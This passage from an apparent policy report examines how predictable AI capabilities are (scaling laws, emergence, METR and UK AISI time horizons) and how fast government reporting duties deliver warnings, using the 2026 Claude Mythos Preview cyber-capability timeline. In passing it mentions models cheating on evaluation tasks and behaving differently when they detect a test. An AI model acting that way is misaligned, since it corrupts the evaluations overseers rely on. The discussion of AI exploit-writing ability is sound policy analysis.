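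The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the opposite complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI had that example in mind when it "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

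When news broke that OpenAI had a "green light" for general release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide the timing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is correct about what the order requires, but it is less convincing as a description of June 2026, when officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one.

Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different companies. A large developer that is already talking to the White House can hardly refuse, while a less prominent one can decline without anyone noticing. This pressure gets the government early access to the best-known models, but it also gives companies a reason to show officials as little as they can. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes work only when they create real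 accountability. Kelley noted that the disclosure of software flaws matured once it had clear channels, timelines and legal protection for people who reported them. The framework may contain some of these, but nobody outside the programme can check.

### Models that never reach release

The 30-day window counts back from a planned release, so it has no start date if the developer doesn't plan one. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A government would particularly want to know about a model that its developer considers too risky to release, because someone could still steal it and the company's own staff could still use it.

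The order lets a developer consult the government about a model under development, and CAISI has evaluated some models that remain unreleased. But the developer has to take the first step, and it has less reason to do so when it has no launch to protect.

De Mooy also notes that the review examines one model at a time, while dangerous capabilities increasingly come from systems in which several models share tools, data and memory. A company might assemble such a system months after the government tested its parts. CAISI could catch this through its access after release if the system is on the market, but not if the company built it for its own research.

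Companies could close much of this gap under their existing agreements by giving CAISI a model when their own staff start using it, and again after a major change. The draft SAFE AI Act would make the first step compulsory.

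## How predictable are new AI capabilities?

Under the BIS rule, a company would have told the government in April about a large training run planned for September. If it could also have predicted the finished model's capabilities reasonably accurately, officials would have had months to prepare, and quarterly notices might have been enough. But if nobody can predict whether a run will produce a slightly better chatbot or a model that can break into power companies' systems, officials learn little more from the notice than when the run will happen. The Future of Life Institute asked for reports within a week because it expected surprises. CCIA thought one or two reports a year would do, which makes sense only if capabilities grow slowly or in ways companies can predict.

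Researchers have argued about this since 2022, at first over arithmetic and exam questions and more recently over attacks on computer networks.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A language model learns by predicting text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, and an equation called a scaling law describes how fast. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reviewed results covering several orders of magnitude and found only tiny deviations from the equation. They argued that this regularity encourages companies to build ever larger models, because engineers can calculate in advance how much it will cost to reach a given loss.

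The same researchers, who worked at Anthropic, then gave three examples of particular skills that had appeared much more abruptly.

| Models | Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | Adding three-digit numbers | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| DeepMind's Gopher | MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25% | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
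| Google's program-writing models | Share of generated programs that solve a given problem | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

The addition results are more convincing evidence of a sudden jump than the Gopher results. Accuracy on addition stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes, then rose tenfold between the two largest. The largest Gopher model had more than 45 times as many parameters as the small ones in the comparison, so the figures don't show how steep the rise was between those sizes.

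Ganguli and colleagues explained that a model's skill at one task can change quickly while its average performance barely moves, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might write. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. A security official who asks whether the next model will write working exploits is asking about a single task, which is harder to predict than average performance.

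They also described a kind of surprise that has little to do with a model's size. People can give a model any input, so a skill may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, seemed to have a single purpose until players got it to discuss any topic they wanted.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named these sudden skills *emergent abilities* and argued that nobody can predict them "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This claim covers only simple extrapolation. A forecaster who knows only that the small models all scored zero cannot predict a score of 80%, but one who measures something else about those models might do better.

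### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probability a model gives to each correct word or symbol improves smoothly. The three researchers replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves across model families, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They accepted that some genuine jumps might remain.

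Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^10.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, a model almost never succeeds until its accuracy at each step passes 70%. A rise from 80% to 95% then takes its success rate from about 11% to about 60%. Evaluators who count correct steps, rather than only finished tasks, see steady progress throughout and can estimate when the model will start to finish the task.

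If answers in the GPT-3 addition test have three digits and the errors are independent, 8% of answers correct means about 43% of digits correct, and 80% means about 93%. The tenfold increase in correct answers then corresponds to roughly a doubling in correct digits.

Security officials have to care about whether an AI can complete a whole task. An exploit that works for nine steps out of ten doesn't let anyone into a system unless a skilled attacker can supply the tenth. The danger can therefore arise suddenly even when AI improves smoothly at the individual steps, but officials can anticipate it if somebody is measuring that improvement.

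### Jumps that survive better measurement

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested whether continuous measures make every jump disappear. The study scored copies of models saved partway through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It used three measures: accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. On all three, performance began to improve markedly only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

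*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. Changing how answers are scored cannot remove this threshold. However, the result doesn't show how many practical skills, such as planning an attack on a network, have such a threshold.

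The dispute is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should be called emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one. For reporting, the answer matters less than whether the developer could have given a useful warning.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition proposed by Du and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer that knows the loss at which a skill appears can estimate, before training or partway through, whether a run will reach that loss.

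However, nobody can know the loss at which a new skill appears until some model has reached it. The first model to find serious software flaws reliably may therefore surprise its developer. A rival that reaches the same point six months later could use the first model as a precedent, but only if it knew that model's loss, measured on comparable text, and companies have little reason to share that figure with each other. A government that collected such figures in confidence could warn the second company, or at least expect its model to gain the skill.

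### Time horizons

Most current forecasts extend a trend in what successive models can do, rather than predicting a model's capabilities from those of smaller models in the same family. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

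METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure a model's time horizon. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, largely because equipment breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

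A horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do but does not identify which ones it can do. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official who had correctly forecast the horizon would still not have known whether GPT-5 could carry out a particular attack that takes people two hours.

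In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling about every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers METR could check.

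### How solid is the trend?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that stretches every task time by the same proportion raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to its better professionals, which would change the slope, and the analysis could not rule this out.

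At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. A forecaster who is right about the trend could still be wrong by that much about when models will be able to do a real week's work.

Measurements of single models are even less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of five to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR had too few long tasks to narrow that range, and in May 2026 it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR (2026) also cautions against relying on its figures for 80% success. It fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can appear to become less reliable at easier ones.

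Forecasts also depend on which curve is extended. METR compared straight-line, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth for models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted best. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analysis of a later version of the data, found that four reasonable models fitted equally well, though their forecasts differed greatly. Such curves usually separate slowly at first, so the choice should matter less for a six-month forecast than for a three-year plan.

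### The British measurements of cyber skill

UK AISI tracks autonomous cyber capability, the main focus of the American order of June 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures horizons at 80% success on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

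In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time |
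|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, since 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software, since 2024 | About 3 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mainly software, with harder tasks | 3.6 months |

Leaving out any single earlier model would have moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on one odd result, but it was still out of date within three months. The new models also reached the limit of the test. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. When a model passes every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its skill.

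### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have predicted the direction of AI progress reasonably well, but its speed less well. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five at the time. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. By the following month, she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR obtained it on harder tasks, so it may not be a fair test of either that forecast or her revised view.

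*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post from early in the year, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November, though the slowdown may yet come in 2027.

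Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

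Outsiders' limited information partly explains the mistake. TheZvi points out that someone looking only at public models could believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made that view much harder to defend. A government without such data may base its forecasts on a mistaken view of past progress.

METR's estimate rests on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

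Some forecasts have overestimated AI capabilities. Several analysts estimate a new model's time horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability. Among the public models that METR had tested, each five-point increase on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared these estimates with data on real research work inside two companies. At 80% success, AI models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for flawed tasks. The estimates from the index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

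Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, while an expert who already knows the project may need far less time. The rest arises because the forecasts are of performance on test tasks, which are tidy and have clear answers, while real work is messy. UK AISI similarly cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against real systems with active defenders. A company could therefore predict its next model's test score very accurately and still leave officials unsure how dangerous the model is.

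### Different skills at different speeds

METR has found similar exponential trends in AI time horizons across several kinds of work, but the horizons themselves differ greatly. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its November tests included research tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

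Even within one company's research, success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Average success rates rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

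Reinforcement learning explains some of the unevenness. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. By that reasoning, officials should expect fast progress in finding software flaws, because a computer can test whether an exploit works. Skills that people can confirm only in a laboratory may advance more slowly, or go unnoticed as they advance because nobody has a quick test for them.

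AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found rapid improvement in every area the institute tested, though performance was doubling every eight months in only some of them. In cybersecurity, models completed half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A single rate of "AI progress" would hide these differences, so a forecast is useful to a government only if it is about a specific skill.

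### Gains without a new training run

A model can also improve a lot without another large training run, as MIRI told BIS in 2024. After UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a later *checkpoint*, a version of the same model saved at another point in its development. The institute tested it on two simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks in which the attacker already had a way in. The newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It completed the other attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

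GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of its ten attempts. If every step had to succeed and the steps were independent, the two results would correspond to success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it suggests that a difference of two percentage points per step can double the number of complete attacks. UK AISI also records the average number of steps each model completes, and this kind of partial score can reveal progress before any attack succeeds.

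Models also perform better when they can run for longer, and recent models benefit most. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in these simulations, 40 times the limit on its shorter tasks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, can raise results further.

Thresholds based on training computation mostly miss these gains. A short extra stage of training may use a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and running a finished model for longer adds nothing to its training total. California includes fine-tuning in its total, but that total only determines whether the law covers a developer and does not trigger a new report each time a model improves.

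Computation may also be getting worse as a predictor. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain Anthropic's speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it called that number very uncertain. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement. If METR is right, a company that told BIS only how many operations it planned to use would omit the main reason its next model might exceed expectations.

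### Should companies file capability forecasts?

Palisade Research proposes that companies forecast their own and others' security-relevant capabilities. This would fill the largest gap in the BIS look-ahead, which covered planned training runs but not their results.

Developers are well placed to make such estimates about their own models. They have the unreleased versions that changed METR's view of the trend, and they know their training losses, partial scores and plans. OpenAI already measures how much its agents speed up research, and it argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators. This duty would be narrower than Palisade's because it covers one kind of capability and concerns only the present. Developers' estimates of what competitors will do are likely to be much less reliable, and BIS could have made those itself by comparing several companies'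 filings.

The duty can still be useful despite the errors described above, though they are a reason to design it carefully. UK AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time implied growth of about 1.7 times over six months, and its revised estimate implied about 2.4 times. Officials could have used either estimate to expect much stronger models within half a year, but not to predict which attack would start to work in April.

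A good forecast would name a test, a success rate, a date and a probability. Without these details it would be nearly useless, because the company could claim afterwards that it had been right. For example, a developer might state in April that there is a 60% chance that one of its models will complete the "Cooling Tower" test in at least half of its attempts by 15 October. It could also report how many steps of the test its current model completes. Officials would learn something from the probability even if no model reached that success rate.

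Forecasts in this form can be graded with the Brier score, which Du and colleagues used on models and which works equally well on companies. In its simplest version, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A company that gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and one that gives it 60% scores 0.36. Scoring would discourage a company from predicting every capability so that nothing counted as a surprise, because most of its predictions would fail. With five abilities and four reports a year, each company would make 20 forecasts, enough to expose gross exaggeration but probably not small biases.

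A forecast filed in April can't reflect a change made in June, like the one made just before the surprise in the earlier example. Companies would therefore need to update their forecasts when a probability changes sharply. They would also need reliable test results to base their forecasts on, which they won't have if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers", and a detailed forecast might contain such information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress, because automated research could speed up that progress with little warning. But they oppose requiring this by law and would limit mandatory public disclosure to risk management.

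A private filing avoids much of that objection. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Congress could also require those summaries to include forecasts for a short list of measurable abilities, which would take modest extra work. The forecasts would considerably improve a scheduled report, but a duty to report discoveries would still be necessary because some abilities would not be on the list.

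### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of dated forecasts. Officials could start one by asking, for each dangerous ability that developers found in 2025 and 2026, what the company had predicted in its internal documents six months earlier. If most abilities arrived within a few months of the expected date, officials could put more trust in scheduled reports that include forecasts. If many abilities had appeared in no forecast, the case for requiring prompt reports of discoveries would be much stronger. The sample would have to include unreleased models and failed predictions, because people tend to write more about surprises.

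Testers could use security tasks to examine the dispute over scoring. UK AISI is building harder simulated attacks, some with active defences. It could record how far several successive models get through an attack that none can complete, then publish a prediction of when one will complete it. Repeatedly accurate predictions would support Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on the tasks governments care about. A jump from little partial progress to complete attacks in a single step would support the researchers who think some thresholds are real.

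Results from new models will make it possible to tell which of the competing growth curves fits best, but only if the tests can still measure those models. That requires many more tasks that take people days or weeks, with several people timed on each. METR would also have to release enough data about those people to show whether the more skilled ones did the harder tasks. Long tasks are expensive to build, and timing ten people on one 40-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work.

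## Can a scheduled report arrive before the harm?

Forecasts will miss some dangerous abilities. Officials then have to wait for the developer to report what its testers found, which can take months on a fixed schedule. How much this delay matters depends on how soon someone hostile can gain the same ability and how long defenders need to prepare.

### How long officials wait

Under a calendar, three numbers determine the reporting delay: the interval between reports (*T*), the time the agency takes to send its questions (*q*) and the time the company has to answer them (*r*). If a discovery is equally likely on any day, it comes on average halfway between two reporting dates. So:

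- average delay = *T*/2 + *q* + *r*
- longest delay = *T* + *q* + *r*

BIS's quarterly dates were about 91 days apart, and companies had 30 days to answer. CCIA wanted one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer. BIS set no deadline for itself, so *q* is zero in the table, which makes all three calendars look faster than they would have been.

| Arrangement | Average delay (days) | Longest delay (days) |
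|---|---|---|
| BIS, quarterly | 76 | 121 |
| CCIA, twice a year | 151 | 243 |
| CCIA, once a year | 243 | 425 |
| Report within seven days of discovery | 7 or less | 7 |
| Report within five days of discovery | 5 or less | 5 |

Further rounds of the BIS procedure would add to these figures. One corrected filing (14 days) and one set of clarifying questions (seven days) would raise the quarterly average to 97 days and the maximum to 142.

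The delay between a discovery and its report depends a lot on luck. If the BIS rule had been in force in 2026, a company that discovered something on 10 April could have owed its answers by 15 May, 35 days later. For a discovery on 16 April, the day after the notice was due, the answers would not have been due until 14 August, 120 days later. Companies also choose when to run their tests. If a company ran the tests most likely to produce unwelcome results just after each filing, its average delay would be close to the maximum.

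The seven-day figure is not quite comparable with the others, because a notice written in a week contains much less information than answers prepared over a month. If officials send questions the day they receive the notice and the company again has 30 days to answer, the full account arrives 37 days after the discovery, which is still about half the average delay under quarterly reporting.

BIS could have saved the same 30 days without changing its quarterly schedule by asking for new test results in the notice. The average delay would have fallen to 46 days and the maximum to 91. Monthly notices with the original 30-day answer period would give nearly the same average, 45 days, and a maximum of about 60, but companies would have to file 12 times a year. A fixed schedule would need weekly reports that include the results to match a seven-day deadline in the worst case.

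### How much changes between reports

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* months. The table takes *d* from METR's November 2026 estimate for time horizons (3.6 months), UK AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks (4.7 months) and METR's average since 2019 (196 days, or about 6.4 months).

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in half a year | Growth in a year |
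|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 6.4 months | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

Suppose that when a company files a report, the best model can do tasks that take a person ten hours. At the fastest rate, that figure would rise to about 18 hours by the next quarterly report, or about 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) by the next annual one. Even at the slowest rate, it would reach 36 hours within a year. An official who reads annual reports would get little help from the previous report in understanding the new one, because the models would be so different.

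A finding also becomes less current before it arrives. At the fastest rate, horizons grow by less than 5% in the week allowed for a prompt report. They slightly more than double in 121 days, the longest quarterly delay, and grow almost 15-fold in 425 days.

But task length is only a proxy for danger. A model that can work alone for twice as long may be no more dangerous if the longer tasks involve office software, while a modest improvement may be enough to let a model complete an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to turn known browser flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits. An official relying on any plausible doubling time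 for task length would not have expected that difference between one model and the next.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the quarterly dates

The arithmetic can be checked against real dates for Mythos Preview, the model that UK AISI found well above its trend. The BIS dates below are hypothetical. They assume that the model's training passed the threshold of 10^26 operations and that BIS sent its questions on the day each notice was due.

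| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the BIS rule would have required | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | | Notice of planned activities | −40 |
| 14 February | | Answers to questions | −10 |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version | | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals that the model exists | | 30 |
| 29 March | Axios reports private warnings to officials | | 33 |
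| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts access | | 42 |
| 15 April | | Notice of planned activities | 50 |
| 7–8 May | Anthropic briefs technology chiefs of federal agencies | | 72–73 |
| 15 May | | Answers to questions | 80 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | 105 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls | | 108 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | | 126 |
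| 15 July | | Notice of planned activities | 141 |

Anthropic had strong evidence of Mythos's capabilities by the end of February. Early signs during training had already suggested a very capable model, and Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first of that kind, before giving staff access on 24 February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher Anthropic pays to attack its models, tried it that month and was staggered by what it could do.

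Over the following weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. A notice filed on 15 January might have mentioned the training run, but the company would have had little reason to list hacking as one of the run's purposes. The answers to BIS's questions would have been due ten days before staff began to use the model.

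Public statements were no better a guide. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but by then their colleagues were using a model that was good at both.

### How officials actually heard

Officials learned about Mythos from private conversations. The earliest firm date for these is 29 March, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The warnings may have started earlier. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left descriptions of the model in a public data store, and that selected customers were already testing it.

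About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the main AI companies about security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places a call by Vance in April and reports that a White House briefing on Mythos had increased his concern. Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before it announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). Anthropic also asked outside groups, including government organisations, to test the model, but it gives no dates.

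The government therefore heard within 33 days of the first internal use, and possibly much sooner. Under the BIS rule, the 15 April notice would have come eight days after the public announcement. The test results would have followed on 15 May, 80 days after staff got the model, close to the 76-day average in the formula. By then Anthropic had briefed the agencies' chief information officers, and it briefed the House Homeland Security Committee at about the same time, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

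CCIA's timetables could have produced much longer delays, depending on which dates BIS chose. The answers would have arrived on 13 September if reports were due each January and July, and in March 2027 if one report were due each January. But if the annual date had been 15 April, the answers would have been due on 14 June, only 30 days later than under the quarterly rule.

A seven-day duty would have required a report between 3 and 7 March, 22 to 26 days before the Axios story, depending on which day in late February counted as the discovery. The time gained could have been shorter, because nobody outside Anthropic and the government has said when the private warnings began.

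Anthropic also had its own timetable. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes the company's safety policy, which promised a general risk report every three to six months. It also promised a discussion of a new model when Anthropic publicly deployed one that was significantly more capable, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The post argues that this was probably late because some launch partners had been using the model for weeks, but the policy didn't define public deployment. It also set no deadline for determining whether an internal model posed such risks, so the 30 days could start whenever the company decided that it did.

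Early notice did not give every agency usable information. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by 19 April. Two days later, it reported that CISA still had no access to the model despite the briefing. If usable information means being able to test one's own systems, the reporting delay for CISA was at least 56 days.

### How long defenders had

A late report does little harm while an AI capability stays inside one well-guarded company. The harm comes when attackers get the capability before defenders have prepared. Defenders' warning time is therefore the time between the capability's discovery and its hostile use, minus the reporting delay.

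A break-in can shorten that period. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and to more than 40 other organisations. TheWrap cites an April Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor. They got in no more than 65 days after Anthropic's staff first used it, and at least 15 days before BIS would have received the test results. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the breach made officials more anxious about giving the model to anyone else.

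Once someone has such a model, an attack may be quick. Senator Mark Warner, relaying a private briefing from the head of the NSA, said that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The break-ins happened in authorised tests on government networks, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. But UK AISI found that the model, though better at attacks than any earlier model, couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The NSA's testers may have had better tools or inside knowledge, so Warner's remark isn't a good measure of what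 a criminal could do.

The other way the ability spreads is through rival developers. In April, UK AISI thought models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview were probably not far behind, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came fairly close in the institute's May results. GPT-5.6, which is reportedly comparable, went on general sale on 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 135 days after Anthropic's staff began using it.

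The gap was smaller for easier tasks. According to The Next Web, the founder of the security company AISLE showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already publicised is much easier than finding it unprompted, so this result is weak evidence of how far small or downloadable models trail on the hardest work, where the remaining lag could be months.

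If we take 135 days as the time before a comparable model went on general sale, the delays in the first table leave these warning times.

| Reporting duty | Average warning (days) | Shortest warning (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day notice | 128 or more | 128 |
| Seven-day notice, then full answers in 30 days | 98 or more | 98 |
| BIS, quarterly | 59 | 14 |
| CCIA, twice a year | −16 | −108 |
| CCIA, once a year | −108 | −290 |

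A negative number means the rival model would go on sale before officials had the test results. Quarterly reports would usually arrive in time to be of some use, while CCIA's options would usually arrive too late. The result depends heavily on the lag. If rivals needed a full year to catch up, reports twice a year would leave at least 122 days of warning, and CCIA's proposal would look much more reasonable. A model on general sale is also less useful to attackers than one without safeguards, so 135 days may be too pessimistic.

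Even 128 days is not long for repairing software. On 7 April, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. One reason was that Anthropic paid security professionals to check the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid flooding the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. Its disclosure rules allow 90 days plus another 45, or 135 in total, before it publishes the details of a flaw. Users then have to install the fix, which hospitals and power companies often can't do quickly.

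Some of this work went quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to International Business Times UK. But by late May, the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years.

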